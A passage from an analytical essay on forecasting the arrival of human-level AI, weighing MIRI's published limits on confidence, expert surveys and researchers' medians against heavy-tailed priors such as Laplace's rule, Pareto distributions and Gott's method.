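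The 2013 limit also permits some very narrow forecasts. Someone who is certain that AI will arrive in 2080 complies, because she gives no probability to dates before 2043 or after 2113. The forecaster described earlier, whose bell curve is centred on 2063 with a standard deviation of 15 years, also complies. He gives AI a 9% chance of arriving before 2043 and practically no chance of arriving after 2113. Muehlhauser argues against this kind of precision in his essay, but the limit he proposes at the end permits it. The 2012 limit excludes both forecasts, because both people are at least 99% sure that AI will arrive before 2100.

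Any forecaster whose median falls between 2043 and 2113 meets the 2013 limit, since she can't have more than half her probability on either side of that window. The limit requires a minimum spread only when the median falls outside the window, and the further outside it falls, the larger that minimum is. A bell curve centred on 2035 needs a standard deviation of just over 15 years to comply, and one centred on 2160 needs about 90 years.

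Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, was blunter: "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" He gave no percentage, but his statement rules out certainty that AGI will arrive in 2080, which Muehlhauser's limit does not. His reason was that the date depends on many separate things, most of them unknown, so even a careful model would mostly return a wide range.

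### Whom the limits exclude

The reply to the charge that the limits are empty is that people held views they exclude. Aaronson is the clearest case, even allowing for his remark that his uncertainty was in the exponent. Suppose his "few thousand years" meant a median of 3,000 years, on a log-normal curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, which makes 300 and 30,000 years reasonable alternatives. He would be 93% sure that AI would take more than 100 years and 94% sure that it would not arrive this century, which breaks both limits. To meet the 2013 limit with the same median, he would need a standard deviation of nearly three orders of magnitude. His range, one standard deviation either way, would then run from about five years to two million, and anyone that uncertain would have little reason to mention thousands of years.

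Some evidence supported Aaronson. The economist Robin Hanson had been asking AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of discussion notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, most of them answered 10% or less and saw no particular acceleration. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take two centuries or more. Someone who was 70% sure of this extrapolation would break the 2013 limit, and Muehlhauser would have to explain why she should be less sure. The best reason available is that AI researchers gave much earlier dates when surveyed about them directly, and nobody knew which kind of answer to believe.

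Among the early forecasts, Kevin Drum's date of 2040 breaks the 2013 limit if he was at least 70% sure of it. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi had predicted that by 2045 machines would do a very significant fraction of human work, if not all of it. Because 2045 is 32 years after the essay, Vardi could be far more confident in his date than Drum and still comply, depending on how much probability he put on the years before 2043. Any sharp cutoff will produce cases like this, and a difference of two years shouldn't matter much.

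Armstrong and Sotala called predictions about AI "as confident as they are diverse". The most common dates in their dataset fall well inside Muehlhauser's 30 years, but its entries are single years, so they can't show how many people were at least 70% sure.

The 2012 limit may also exclude Yudkowsky's view. In 2009 he called it "pretty obvious" that people would build a self-improving AI within a century, and someone who finds an outcome obvious would probably give it at least a 90% chance. His view could still fit the limit if he put enough of that probability between 2100 and 2109, but he had leaned towards earlier dates. On a natural reading, then, the chapter from Yudkowsky's own institute counts against both sides of the 2009 conversation.

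### The surveys measured against the limits

The same check applies to the expert surveys. The table gives median answers from the surveys listed in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, including three that Vincent Müller and Bostrom published in 2014. The surveys had no question about 2043, so the figures in that column are estimates based on a straight-line rise in the chance of arrival between the dates given.

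| Survey | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance by 2043 | Keeps to the 2012 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2050 | 2150 | 37% | Yes |
| Baum and colleagues | 2040 | 2075 | 53% | No |
| Kruel | 2035 | 2070 | 59% | No |
| Müller and Bostrom, general AI conferences | 2040 | 2065 | 55% | No |
| Müller and Bostrom, Greek AI association | 2050 | 2093 | 41% | No |
| Müller and Bostrom, philosophy of AI conference | 2048 | 2080 | 42% | No |

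All six surveys keep to the 2013 limit, though Kruel's could break it if most of the probability between 2035 and 2070 came early. Sandberg and Bostrom's keeps to it however the probability is spread between the reported dates, because its median is in the window. Only Sandberg and Bostrom's also keeps to the 2012 limit, so that limit conflicts with more of the surveys, even though the 2013 limit sounds stricter because its percentage is lower.

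These figures are medians, so they hide some individual answers that conflict with the limit. Kruel's 19 full sets of answers had a median 90% date of 2070, so at least ten of those experts gave 2070 or earlier, which breaks the limit. The median in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey is within the limit, but up to half of the 30 respondents could have given a 90% date before 2100.

Part of the conflict arises because Kruel asked respondents to assume no catastrophes, while the 2012 limit makes no such assumption. Someone who gives AI a 95% chance of arriving by 2100 if nothing goes badly wrong, and a 10% chance of being prevented by a disaster, has an overall estimate of about 86%, which is within the limit. This adjustment could bring many respondents within the limit, though not those who were nearly certain and expected no disasters.

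Müller and Bostrom also surveyed the 100 most cited living AI scientists. In a 2015 review for Open Philanthropy, which was considering grants on AI risk, Muehlhauser judged this the only survey that avoided the usual problems with who was asked. He gave its median date for a 50% chance of AGI as 2050. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* gives 2040, but its figures for this group match those for all of Müller and Bostrom's respondents combined, so they are probably a mistake. With either date, the scientists' estimates stay within the 2013 limit on confidence.

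Muehlhauser and Salamon could fairly say that the surveys show experts are overconfident, but then they can't also cite those experts in support of the limit. Someone who trusts the surveys more than Muehlhauser and Salamon did could as easily conclude that 90% was the wrong limit.

### A "significant probability" this century

The 2012 limit implies a minimum probability that AI will arrive this century, because anyone who is less than 90% sure that it will not arrive must give it more than a 10% chance of arriving. A "significant probability" only has to mean that much, and MIRI needed this part of the argument most.

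One reader of a draft of the chapter, who had never read an article about AI, liked the discussion of forecasting but could not see how this conclusion followed from it. The reader suggested that Muehlhauser and Salamon list the difficult benchmarks AI had already reached. Another reader wanted something more specific than "significant", ideally a full probability curve.

The newcomer was right, since someone can accept the whole review of forecasting methods and still give AI a 2% chance this century. The case against such a low estimate therefore depends on the three reasons, which differ in strength. Past milestones show that the field makes progress, but not how much more it needs. Possible accelerators have to be weighed against the possible obstacles that Muehlhauser and Salamon had just used to argue against confidence that AI will arrive this century.

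Whole brain emulation is a better reason to put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 above 10%, because it offers a second route. Someone who gives emulation a 20% chance of succeeding by then is already over 10% without counting any other kind of AI. A critic then has to argue that emulation in particular is very unlikely this century, which is a much more definite claim than "AI is hard". A critic who thinks the neuroscience is centuries away can still argue this.

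Muehlhauser and Salamon admitted that technological forecasting was not advanced enough to make their claim scientific, but they thought the claim was reasonable. This is a fair defence when the threshold is as low as 10%. It would be a poor defence of a claim that AI will probably arrive by, say, 2060, but they made no such claim.

### Different medians within MIRI

People at MIRI had more definite views than the published limits. Later in 2013, Muehlhauser wrote in a LessWrong discussion that his median date for AGI was about 2065, provided that science did not come to a general halt. He added that no published progress in AI had ever changed this date, and that he had revised it only after learning how bad the 2008 financial crisis had been and how little elites had done about its causes. That made him expect less economic growth and therefore a slightly later date. He also recalled that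 Yudkowsky's median was around 2035.

A draft of Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gave his median estimate as about 2035 and that of Carl Shulman, a researcher closely connected with MIRI, as about 2080. When a reader asked how he had calculated 2035, Yudkowsky said that trying to time an intelligence explosion was in many ways "a huge distraction" and that he might take the dates out. The published version gives only the forty-five-year gap between the two medians.

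Yudkowsky had been surprised to discover that his forecast differed from Shulman's. Shulman had written online that his median date for AGI, assuming no catastrophe intervened, was near the end of the century. Yudkowsky, who regarded a late date as good news, replied that this seemed "enormously optimistic". When he asked Shulman in person for a figure, Shulman averaged his last several predictions and got 2083.

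Shulman argued that hardware progress would probably slow greatly during the century, and that software for games, speech and vision was not improving much faster than it used to. At those rates, many tasks far easier than general intelligence would still take decades. He also noted that the people who expected AI before 2050 were mostly enthusiasts. Yudkowsky answered by imagining that AI had arrived only in 2120, with no major catastrophe before then. He would then have to conclude that Moore's law had almost stopped within ten or twenty years of 2013, that academic AI had stagnated, that nanotechnology had made no real progress and that Sandberg was wrong about nearly everything about brain emulation.

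Shulman found this list less strange than Yudkowsky did. Transistor parts were due to shrink to the size of atoms within those ten or twenty years, a natural point for Moore's law to falter, and Sandberg's simulation of emulation dates was centred on about 2075. Shulman said his own estimate was neither stable nor solid, and that he would revise it a lot if he saw the views of people with strong records in forecasting technology.

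People can be unsure when AI will arrive and still disagree sharply about what is likely in the next few decades. Yudkowsky and Shulman both described themselves as very uncertain, and both could keep to the 2013 limit. But assuming a constant hazard rate, Yudkowsky's median would imply a 61% chance of AI by 2043, and Shulman's would imply 26%. Yudkowsky rightly thought such a gap between two very uncertain people was "too large to ignore".

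These medians also suggest why a tighter limit would have been hard to defend. If Muehlhauser had set the threshold at 50%, everyone's median would have had to fall between 2043 and 2113. His own median of 2065 and Shulman's of 2083 would have met that limit, but Yudkowsky's of 2035 would not, and Muehlhauser would have had to argue that the co-founder of his institute was being unreasonable. Even a 60% threshold would have excluded Yudkowsky if his hazard rate was constant.

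### Limits, distributions and scores

A limit on confidence rules out some probability distributions over arrival dates, but it doesn't assign a chance to every range of dates as a distribution does. Yudkowsky insisted that a person who says "I don't know" about the date must still have some distribution in mind, just a broad one. Muehlhauser had a distribution, or at least its midpoint, but his essay gave readers only the limit he thought they should stay within.

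Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If AI arrives before 2043, Ann, who gave that a 69% chance, scores 0.10, and Bill, who gave it 31%, scores 0.48. If it does not, their scores are reversed. The limit has no score in either case, because it permitted both forecasts and every other probability below 70%. Yet Muehlhauser had recommended in the same essay that people make estimates that could be scored.

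Full distributions can be compared even before AI arrives. Of the three timelines with a median of 2063 described earlier, the bell curve gave a 99.6% chance that the decade after 2013 would pass without AI, the constant hazard rate gave 87% and the falling hazard rate gave 83%. A decade without AI favours the bell curve over the falling hazard rate by a factor of about 1.2. An arrival by 2033 would favour the falling hazard rate by a factor of more than ten. A single arrival can't show whether someone is well calibrated, but it can favour one forecast over another. A reader of the 2012 draft responded to its remark that experts often do little better than chance by saying that, when forecasts are distributions, we can only say that one scored better than another.

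In Muehlhauser's defence, the limits were claims about what the evidence justified at the time, so a later event can't refute them by itself. Someone who says that a fair coin has a 75% chance of landing heads is wrong even if it lands heads. To challenge the limits, a critic had to produce evidence, available in 2013, that supported more confidence than they allowed. This makes the limits useful in an argument with someone who is sure of a date, such as 2040 or the year 5000, because that person has to produce the evidence. They are much less useful to someone who already accepts that the date is uncertain and wants to know how likely AI is in the next twenty years.

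AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* reflects the difference. Its entry for Muehlhauser's essay gives no arrival date and describes the essay as an argument for uncertainty. Fallenstein and Mennen's paper, published seven months later, commits to a whole distribution, so its entry gives a median of about 60 years.

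## A heavy-tailed prior from the years without AI

The poor record of AI forecasting suggests that the range of dates should be wide, but not how wide. A second argument does produce numbers, using only the fact that researchers had tried for more than fifty years to build AI without succeeding.

### A coin tossed once a year

Muehlhauser and Salamon made this argument in a footnote to their 2012 chapter. They imagined a weighted coin that decides each year whether AI arrives. Nobody knows the weighting, but by 2012 the coin had come up "no AI" 56 times in a row since 1956.

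If the coin gave AI a 90% chance each year, the probability of such a run would be 0.1^56, which is practically zero. With a yearly chance of 10% it would be 0.9^56, or 0.3%, and with 1% it would be 57%. The run therefore favours a 1% coin over a 10% coin by a factor of about 200, and anyone who thought in 1956 that the yearly chance might be 10% should have nearly given up the idea by 2012.

The same run is very weak evidence for one low rate over another. Suppose one coin would bring AI after 200 years on average and another after 2 million. The probability of 56 years without AI is 76% with the 200-year coin and almost 100% with the other, so the evidence favours the slower coin by a factor of only 1.3. Someone who thought the two equally likely in 1956 should have given the 200-year coin 43% and the slower one 57% in 2012. The factor would reach ten after about 460 years without AI.

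The table shows what happens to a forecaster who starts in 1956 with five possible coins and gives each a 20% chance of being the real one.

| Yearly chance of AI | Chance of 56 years without AI | Chance in 2012 that this is the real coin |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 57% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 38% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 40% |

Her chance of AI in the coming year falls from 20% at the start to about 0.3% in 2012, almost entirely because she has ruled out the coins in the top two rows. She considers the remaining three roughly equally likely, although their average waits range from 100 to 10,000 years.

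The choice of coins is arbitrary, but it affects the forecast. If she had added a sixth coin with a yearly chance of 0.001%, the 56 years without AI would have given her no reason to drop it, and she would have forecast a later arrival. The model shows how a forecaster should change her mind as the years pass, but she has to choose the initial weights herself. Muehlhauser and Salamon offered the model only as a way to generate a prior, which other evidence could then change.

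### Why Fallenstein and Mennen forecast the time to taxi

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, went further and proposed a full distribution over the time to taxi. In a passage MIRI quoted, they describe this as predicting when "this epistemic state with respect to AGI will change", meaning not knowing how far away AGI is.

This makes sense because a forecast based on ignorance should apply only while the ignorance lasts. A passenger on a platform with no timetable can estimate when the train will come only from how long she has waited. Once a sign shows that the train is four minutes away, her wait so far no longer matters. Likewise, researchers who knew what was still missing from AGI could estimate how long each part would take, and they would no longer need to consider the number of years since 1956.

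It also answers an oddity that Yudkowsky pointed out in 2009, that two days before AI arrived, a forecaster who reasons from the wait so far would still expect another century without it. If researchers can see AI coming by then, the forecaster will have stopped reasoning this way. She would still expect a long wait two days before the taxiing starts, but that is less strange, because an idea that makes a problem clear can arrive with little warning.

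The drawback of forecasting the time to taxi is that one must still add the time from taxiing to takeoff to get a forecast for AGI. If the median time to taxi is 57 years and the rest always takes 20, the median for AGI is 77 years. There might also be no taxiing, because researchers could keep improving a method that works without knowing how much further it has to go, and reach AGI before they have a clear idea of what remains.

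Fallenstein and Mennen supported a Pareto distribution over the time to taxi with Laplace's rule of succession with an unknown hazard rate, dimensional analysis, and a connection to stable distributions. All three are standard tools, and Laplace's rule is the most similar to the coin example.

### Laplace's rule and an unknown hazard rate

In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace addressed the question of how likely something is to end soon when the only evidence is how long it has lasted, such as the chance that the sun will not rise tomorrow. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023), a study of why things that have lasted a long time often go on to last much longer, describes his approach. Laplace imagined an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. Someone draws balls one at a time, putting each back before drawing the next, and the first *n* are all white.

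Laplace supplied the initial weights that the coin model lacks by treating every possible share of black balls, from none to all, as equally likely. If the share is *p*, the chance of *n* white balls in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p*. Likewise, the chance of *n* + 1 white balls in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next ball is white after *n* white ones, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the chance that it is black is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year since 1956 was a draw and AI is a black ball, a forecaster in 2013 had seen 57 white balls and should have given AI a 1/59 chance, or 1.7%, of arriving in the next year.

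The rule gives different answers depending on the unit of time. Suppose someone has watched for one year without seeing the event and wants the chance of it happening in the next. Counting in years, she has seen one white ball, and the rule gives 1/3. Counting in months, she has seen twelve, and the chance of at least one black ball in the next twelve is 12/25, or 48%. *Survival Times and Probabilities* points out that units of time are arbitrary and should not affect the result. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* aims to remove the same inconsistency. The difference is small for AI in 2013 because 57 years already supplies many draws. The chance of AI within 30 years is about 34% whether the count is in years or months.

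The remedy is to replace the draws with a hazard rate, which applies continuously. If the rate is *k* per year, the chance that the event has not happened after *t* years is e^(−*kt*). Ord assumes that *k* is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum *K*. Averaging over these rates gives a chance of (1 − e^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*) that the event has not happened after *t* years. The exponential term soon becomes too small to matter, which leaves 1/(*Kt*).

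For a forecaster who has already waited *n* years, the chance of waiting at least *t* more is the chance of waiting at least *n* + *t* years, 1/(*K*(*n* + *t*)), divided by the chance of waiting at least *n* years, 1/(*Kn*). The maximum rate, *K*, cancels out, leaving *n*/(*n* + *t*). Her median further wait is *n* years, since *n*/(*n* + *n*) is one half. Her total wait follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.

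Different initial weights give different exponents. If the weight on each rate is proportional to *k*^(*a* − 1), the same calculation gives (*n*/(*n* + *t*))^*a*. Equal weights correspond to *a* = 1. A smaller *a* puts more weight on rates near zero and makes long waits more likely.

The heavy tail in this model comes from uncertainty about the true hazard rate. Each possible rate is constant and would not produce a heavy tail by itself. As years pass without AI, the forecaster gradually gives up the high rates, so her estimate of the yearly chance falls to about 1/*n* after *n* years. Ord compares this to watching a radioactive particle of unknown half-life. The longer it goes without decaying, the more reason the observer has to think it was stable all along, even though its stability has not changed. Similarly, a forecaster can lower her estimate of the yearly chance of AI without believing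 that the field has slowed down.

Ord shows that the distribution can keep its heavy tail even if AI research becomes more likely to succeed each year as the field gains people and money. If the true hazard rate grows in proportion to some power of time, and only its scale is unknown, the distribution still has a power-law tail, with a larger exponent. A rate that grew steadily from zero in 1956 would give an exponent of 2 and a median further wait of about 24 years from 2013.

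But the heavy tail disappears if the hazard rate grows exponentially, as computing power had for decades. Suppose the chance of success per year had doubled every ten years since 1956, from an unknown starting level. The same calculation would then give a median further wait of ten years from 2013, a 90% chance of success within 33 years, and a 0.1% chance of waiting more than a century. This confident forecast of early success would exceed both of the limits on confidence that MIRI had published. A forecaster who uses Laplace's rule to argue for wide uncertainty therefore has to deny that the chance of success was rising with computing power in this way. Muehlhauser had grounds to deny it because he thought that extra hardware would not supply the missing ideas, but that view comes from knowledge about AI rather than from the count of years.

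Laplace's equal weights are also hard to defend at the beginning of the count. Before any draws, the rule gives a 1/2 chance that the first ball is black. A forecaster who had used it at the Dartmouth workshop would have given AI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The LessWrong post *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* argues that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, and uses AGI as its example. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy also found a 50% chance on the first trial implausibly high. He generalised the rule to allow a lower starting chance, and his central estimate for AGI by the end of 2036 was 8%, compared with about 20% from Laplace's rule counting from 1956.

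This is a serious objection, because the optimistic start still affects the forecast decades later. Someone who thought in 1956 that a yearly chance above 1% was very unlikely would have learned little from the next 57 years without AI, since she had expected them. Her estimate of the yearly chance in 2013 would be well below 1.7%. Epoch AI likewise expects Laplace's rule to do particularly badly when prior knowledge suggests a long wait and the period of observation has been short. Whether 57 years counts as short depends on how hard one thinks AI is, which Aaronson and Yudkowsky already disagreed about.

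### The argument from units

Dimensional analysis doesn't require choosing weights over hazard rates. Physicists use the units of the quantities in a law to work out what form the law can take. Here the law would give the chance of waiting at least *t* more years after *n* years without the event.

If the forecaster knows only *n*, her probability can depend only on the ratio of *t* to *n*, because a probability has no units and must stay the same whether she measures both times in years or in months. The chance of waiting another 57 years after 57 must therefore equal the chance of waiting another 200 after 200, since the total wait doubles in both cases.

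Let *h* be the chance that the total wait doubles. To quadruple, the wait must double twice, and the forecaster reasons the same way after the first doubling as before it. The chance of quadrupling is therefore *h*², the chance of growing eightfold is *h*³, and so on. Only a power law multiplies the chance by the same factor with each doubling, so the answer must have the form (*n*/(*n* + *t*))^*a*, where *h* = 2^(−*a*). The argument from units does not determine *a*, which is 1 if each doubling has a 50% chance and 2 if each has a 25% chance.

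Timelines that don't follow a power law assume a particular length of time. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of no AI might halve every fifty years, and a bell curve might have a standard deviation of 15 years. A forecaster with no basis for such a figure cannot justify either shape, which leaves only the power law.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that *n* is all she knows. People in 2013 knew of other lengths of time that might matter to AI, such as how long computing power took to double or how long a research career lasts. If she thinks that any of these affects how soon AI will arrive, the chance can also depend on its ratio to *n*, and then a power law no longer follows. Fallenstein and Mennen could reply that nobody knew how to connect those figures to the time to taxi. That reply is fairly strong, since Muehlhauser had looked for a trend that led to human-level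 AI and had not found one, but it requires these lengths of time to be useless for the forecast, not just hard to use.

### Adding up many waits

The remaining support applies if the field must find a series of ideas, one after another, before it can see how far away AGI is. The total wait until that point is then the sum of the waits for each idea.

Statisticians call a distribution stable if adding independent quantities that follow it gives the same shape again, only stretched or shifted. The bell curve is the familiar example. Stable distributions matter here because, by a theorem, they are the only shapes that the sum of more and more independent quantities of the same kind can settle into after rescaling. Except for the bell curve and a single fixed value, every stable distribution has at least one power-law tail. For waits, which can't be negative, the exponent of that tail must be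 below 1. Very long waits then become rarer as they do in a Pareto distribution, although the rest of the curve looks different.

Ord discusses a mechanism of this kind from the writer Nassim Taleb. A thing's robustness drifts up and down at random, and the thing ends when its robustness falls below a certain level. The time until it ends has a power-law tail with an exponent of 1/2. Research might behave similarly if the field gets closer to a clear view of AGI when an approach looks promising and further away when the approach fails. In this model, a path twice as long typically takes four times as long to cover, because one half usually contains a very long delay that makes up most of the total. The median further wait is three times the wait so far, so for AI in 2013 it would have been 171 years.

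This argument appeals to a forecaster who knows little, because more missing ideas stretch the distribution without changing its shape. But it works only if the wait for each idea has a heavy tail. Otherwise the distribution of the total wait approaches a bell curve, which is much narrower relative to the typical total. For example, if the field needed 25 ideas in succession, each with a constant hazard rate of 25% a year, the total would take 100 years on average. Its 80% interval would run from about 75 to 126 years, because quick and slow ideas would largely offset each other.

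Hilbert's list of problems suggests that waits for ideas can be very uneven, which is some reason to prefer the heavy tail to the bell curve. This evidence is weak, though, because 23 problems are too few to measure the exponent of a tail, and mathematicians chose to work on some of them much more than on others. Of Fallenstein and Mennen's three arguments for the heavy tail, this one shows the least about AI. It shows that a sum of waits would have a heavy tail if the individual waits did. It also does not quite agree with Laplace's rule, which gives an exponent of exactly 1.

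### The formula applied to 2013

The forecast depends on the starting date and exponent chosen for the formula. For example, if the starting date is that of the Dartmouth workshop, *n* is 57 in 2013. With an exponent *a* of 1, the chance of waiting at least *t* more years is then 57/(57 + *t*).

| Further wait | Year | Chance that the wait is over by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2023 | 15% |
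| 30 years | 2043 | 34% |
| 57 years | 2070 | 50% |
| 100 years | 2113 | 64% |
| 513 years | 2526 | 90% |
| 1,000 years | 3013 | 95% |

A forecaster who used these figures for AGI itself would stay within both published limits on confidence. She would give AGI a 34% chance of arriving before 2043, a 36% chance of arriving after 2113 and a 60% chance of arriving by 2100. Her median of 2070 is close to the 2065 that Muehlhauser gave in 2013 and lies between Yudkowsky's median and Shulman's. So people at MIRI who had thought about the subject for years arrived at medians not far from what a count of years alone gives. It is hard to say whether that supports the formula or suggests that their other knowledge of AI was not much help in forecasting.

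She differs more from the survey respondents. In Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 90% chance of AI was 2150, and hers is 2526. But even her distribution gives little probability to Aaronson's view, with only a 2% chance of a wait longer than 3,000 years. A forecaster would expect a wait that long only if she knew, or thought she knew, something discouraging about AI.

The distribution has no finite mean. If we count every wait longer than 1,000 years as exactly 1,000, the average further wait is about 167 years. Raising that cap to a million years increases the average to about 557, and it grows without limit as the cap rises. Longer waits are less likely, but their probability falls too slowly to keep the average finite. This forecaster could therefore give a median and an 80% interval, but not an expected date.

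Ord warns that averages of this kind depend entirely on waits far longer than anyone has evidence about, and that a factor missing from the model might cut off these extreme values. He thinks medians, and even the 90% point, are less affected by this. But a modest amount of knowledge can still move the 90% point a long way, and it changes the far tail, the distribution's most unusual feature, even more. His derivation needs hazard rates arbitrarily close to zero, and if the forecaster is certain that the rate is above some minimum, the far tail becomes exponential. Suppose she is sure that the chance of success is never below 0.2% a year, perhaps because she thinks brain emulation would eventually produce AGI. Her median further wait falls only from 57 years to 47, but her 90% point falls from 513 years to about 273, and her chance of waiting more than 1,000 years falls from 5% to 0.7%.

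### Plays, leaders and human lifespans

The same formula can be derived another way, and people have tested its predictions on other subjects. The astrophysicist Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969 and reasoned that he had no reason to think he was visiting at a special point in its existence, so there was a 50% chance that his visit was in the middle half of its lifetime. He concluded that the Wall would last between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. Gott published the method in 1993.

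Ord reports two larger tests. On the day his paper appeared, Gott used the method to give each of the 44 plays then running on Broadway a range with a 95% chance of being right. By 2016, 42 of the plays had closed, all within their ranges. For 313 world leaders in power on that same day, the method was right 94% of the time. Someone using it for AI in 2013, with 1956 as the start, would have got a 95% range of about a year and a half to 2,223 more years.

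Gott also gave a Bayesian version, which bears on Aaronson's 2009 objection to spreading belief evenly over all exponents. It starts from that even spread, which gives a total wait of *T* years a weight proportional to 1/*T*. Observing that *n* years have passed rules out every *T* shorter than *n*, but the remaining weights still add up to infinity. Gott then multiplied each weight by 1/*T* again, because a longer wait contains more moments at which someone could be asking the question, so any particular moment is less likely. The weights are then proportional to 1/*T*² and have a finite total, which gives the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. Aaronson was right that an even spread over exponents is not a probability distribution, but with Gott's extra step it leads to one, and to the forecast Yudkowsky had described.

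The extra step is open to doubt for AI because it assumes that a forecaster in 2013 is asking at a random point in the whole wait. People do not ask about AI at random times. Muehlhauser wrote his essay in a week when several journalists were making predictions, and such interest might well rise as AI gets closer.

Good coverage in tests like Gott's is also weaker evidence than it looks, as Ord shows with human lifespans. Suppose someone asks every person their age in every year of their life, and each time predicts that they will live that many more years. Exactly half of these predictions will be too low and half too high, whatever the pattern of human deaths. Yet the individual errors are enormous, because the method predicts four more years for a four-year-old and 80 more for a man of 80. Actuaries do far better because they have records of how long other people lived.

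Nobody had records of that kind for AI. Ord thinks the estimate that something will last as long again as it already has can be a good starting point when there is little other information, and may be the best one if its age is the only relevant information. He adds that Gott's Bayesian version is "highly dependent on knowing exactly nothing", since any further fact about the thing changes the distribution. Fallenstein and Mennen's title is a question about what can be said when people know so little, and these forecasts are most secure when people know nothing except the thing's age.

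### The highest chance comes first

With any of these Pareto distributions, the yearly chance of AGI arriving is highest at the start and then falls. In the illustration, AGI has a 15% chance of arriving in the first decade after 2013, 11% in the second and 9% in the third. This early peak led Fallenstein and Mennen to put more emphasis on short-term strategies.

A participant in the online discussion *Forecasting thread AI timelines* objected that another forecaster's Laplace-style distribution gave more probability to the next few years than to any later period of the same length, and even to the next few seconds than to any later few seconds. The participant thought that people had plenty of information against AGI within three months or a year, and suggested a distribution that starts low, rises to a bump at some debatable later date and only then declines according to Laplace's rule.

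The objection is convincing for AGI itself. In 2013 researchers could see what their best systems did, and none was a few months' work away from matching humans in virtually all domains. The formula would have given a 1.7% chance of AGI within a year, and a well-informed person could reasonably have given much less. The objection is weaker against a forecast of the time to taxi. Inspecting existing systems can show that they are far from human-level, but it is a poorer guide to whether somebody is about to have the idea that makes the remaining distance clear.

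## Whether the prior rests on evidence or on chosen assumptions

A Pareto forecast made in 2013 uses only one observation, that researchers had already worked for *n* years without building AGI. The forecaster chooses the starting year and the exponent *a* in the formula (*n*/(*n* + *t*))^*a*, which gives the chance that AGI takes at least *t* more years. Defenders of such forecasts think ignorance about AI justifies these choices, while critics think the choices largely determine the forecast.

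### The starting date and the exponent

The table applies the formula to AGI. Alan Turing published his paper on machine intelligence in 1950, the Dartmouth workshop took place in 1956, and researchers held the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008.

| Counting from | Exponent | Chance of AGI within 30 years of 2013 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1 | 32% | 2076 |
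| 1956 | 1 | 34% | 2070 |
| 2008 | 1 | 86% | 2018 |
| 1956 | 1/2 | 19% | 2184 |
| 1956 | 2 | 57% | 2037 |

Starting the count in 1956 rather than 1950 makes little difference, because six years is a small part of the wait, but starting it in 2008 makes a large difference. Someone could defend 2008 by arguing that most AI researchers had worked on narrower problems, so their failure to build AGI is weak evidence about what people trying to build it could do. But the field's founders were trying to build it too. In his 2021 Open Philanthropy report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson notes that the Dartmouth organisers started from the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. It would also be odd to move a median forecast forward by 52 years because some researchers had founded a conference.

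The exponent is harder to argue about because few people have intuitions about exponents. Even the popular saying that things tend to last as long again as they already have is ambiguous. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot meant that they do so on average, which Ord shows requires an exponent of 2. If the saying is about the median instead, the exponent is 1. Both readings can't be true of the same thing. For AI in 2013, an exponent of 2 gives a 57% chance of arrival within 30 years, while an exponent of 1 gives 34%.

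Davidson describes the same choice as a number of "virtual successes", imaginary successes that the forecaster counts before the first real attempt. Laplace's rule starts with one. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates the effect with a forecaster who starts at a yearly chance of 1/100 and then sees 100 failures. With one virtual success she lowers her estimate to 1/200, but with ten she lowers it only to 1/110, because she was surer of her starting figure. Davidson thought that numbers outside the range from 1/2 to 1 had odd consequences. Within that range, the Laplace-style chance of AGI by 2036 varied from 11% to 20%.

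Muehlhauser's 2013 limit on confidence holds under most of these choices. With an exponent of 1, a forecaster who starts counting anywhere between about 1780 and 2000 gives less than 70% to AGI before 2043 and less than 70% to AGI after 2113. If she counts from 1956, any exponent between about 0.35 and 2.8 also meets the limit. So the formula is fairly good support for the advice to be unsure. It is much worse for estimating the probability of AGI before 2043, since with an exponent of 1, starting dates between 1780 and 2000 give anything from 11% to 70%.

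### A prior for other evidence to change

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) acknowledged this objection in *Intelligence Explosion*, in the same footnote that introduced the yearly coin toss. They conceded that a different starting point gives a different result, and mentioned Turing's paper and the 2008 conference as alternatives. They defended the model on the grounds that it supplied only a prior.

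That defence works when the other evidence is strong. Suppose three forecasters give AGI within 30 years a 19%, 34% and 86% chance. They then learn something that is five times as likely if AGI will take more than 30 years as it is if AGI will come sooner. Their estimates should fall to about 4%, 10% and 55%. The first now thinks AGI by 2043 is very unlikely and the third thinks it is more likely than not, although they have seen the same fairly strong evidence.

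Muehlhauser's review of surveys and trends had found nothing that strong. The two arguments for wide uncertainty are therefore in some tension, because the arbitrary parts of the prior remain longer when the available evidence is worse. Muehlhauser and Salamon could accept this because they drew no particular date from the coin model, but it was harder to accept for Fallenstein and Mennen, who offered a distribution as their forecast.

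### Whether a long past is evidence of a long future

Physicists had been arguing about this kind of inference since 1993, when Gott published his rule that observers should assume they are seeing a thing at an ordinary moment in its existence. The rule became notorious when he applied it to humanity's survival.

The physicist Carlton Caves objected that the rule had far less general predictive power than Gott claimed. People usually know something about how long things of a given kind last, and that knowledge should override the rule. For example, a 12-year-old dog does not have a 50% chance of reaching 24, even if the observer visits on a randomly chosen day.

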